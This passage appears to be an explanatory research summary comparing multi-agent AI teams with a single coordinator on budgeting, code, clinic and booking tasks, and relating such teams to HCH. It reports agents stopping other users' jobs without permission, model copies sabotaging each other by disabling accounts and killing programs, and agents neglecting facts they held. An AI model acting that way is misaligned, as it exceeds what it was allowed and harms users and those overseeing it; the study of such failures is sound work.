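The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. On the computing budget, Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible result and the coordinator 64%. On the code queue, the figures were 81% and 92%. At the clinic, where information about urgent patients arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams handled 70% of cases successfully and the coordinator 85%. In group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams.

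Missing information mattered most in the group orders and bookings. Someone nearly always sent the user's request to the agent who would complete the purchase, but that agent had read it in only 47% to 67% of cases. Agents who had read the request followed it far more often. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 attempts, 46% succeeded with no change, and 73% succeeded when the system blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Letting only a designated leader check out hardly helped, because the leader could also have unread messages.

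At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often had the information they needed but didn't act on it. In 57% of the cases where a patient whose information was scattered missed the deadline, the agent handling the booking had every relevant fact. Many of these agents offered a later day rather than move a routine appointment. Clearer instructions to book urgent patients and follow through raised the success rate across all clinic scenarios from 71% to 95%. That was higher than the coordinator's 84%, but the coordinator hadn't received the new instructions.

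In the computing budget experiment, agents had divided loyalties and no leader. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, which Opus 5 agents never did. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size. With instructions to put the most valuable work first, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator.

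Agents given incompatible instructions can come into conflict even when they are copies of one model. For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies sabotaged each other's work, for instance by disabling accounts and killing competing programs. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, but in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never resolved.

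### How closely the agents resemble copies of H

Most of these teams resemble HCH in that every agent runs on the same model and nobody has told it to do harm. But HCH is built from a particular person whose judgement the user has chosen to trust, while these teams are built from a model trained to be helpful. HCH's workers also don't serve separate users, so they have no conflicting interests to represent.

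The sepsis coders could see much more than a worker in HCH can, including each other's files and the finished program running, so isolation can't explain why they left the program's failures alone. In HCH, each worker is responsible for answering one question, which should reduce this problem, but nobody below the top is responsible for the whole. A copy who notices that the station lift is broken may still assume that whoever is checking pushchair access will report it.

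Li and Wang's coordinator and helpers come closer to HCH, because each helper sees only its own assignment and findings, and the coordinator sees only the helpers' reports. The supervisor trees in *MasDrift* are also shaped like HCH, but the workers at the bottom can send payments themselves, whereas a worker in HCH can only pass an answer back up the tree.

HCH's workers would probably be even more alike than these agents, which can be a weakness. Anthropic found that 18 of 30 agents starting at the same time gave their branch of a shared project the same name. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine copies of the model Sol completed an average of 5.1 of eight jobs when every copy received the same number, and 7.3 when each received a different number, which gave the copies a way to make different choices. HCH's workers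 receive different questions, which should help in the same way, though the workers would still share H's blind spots.
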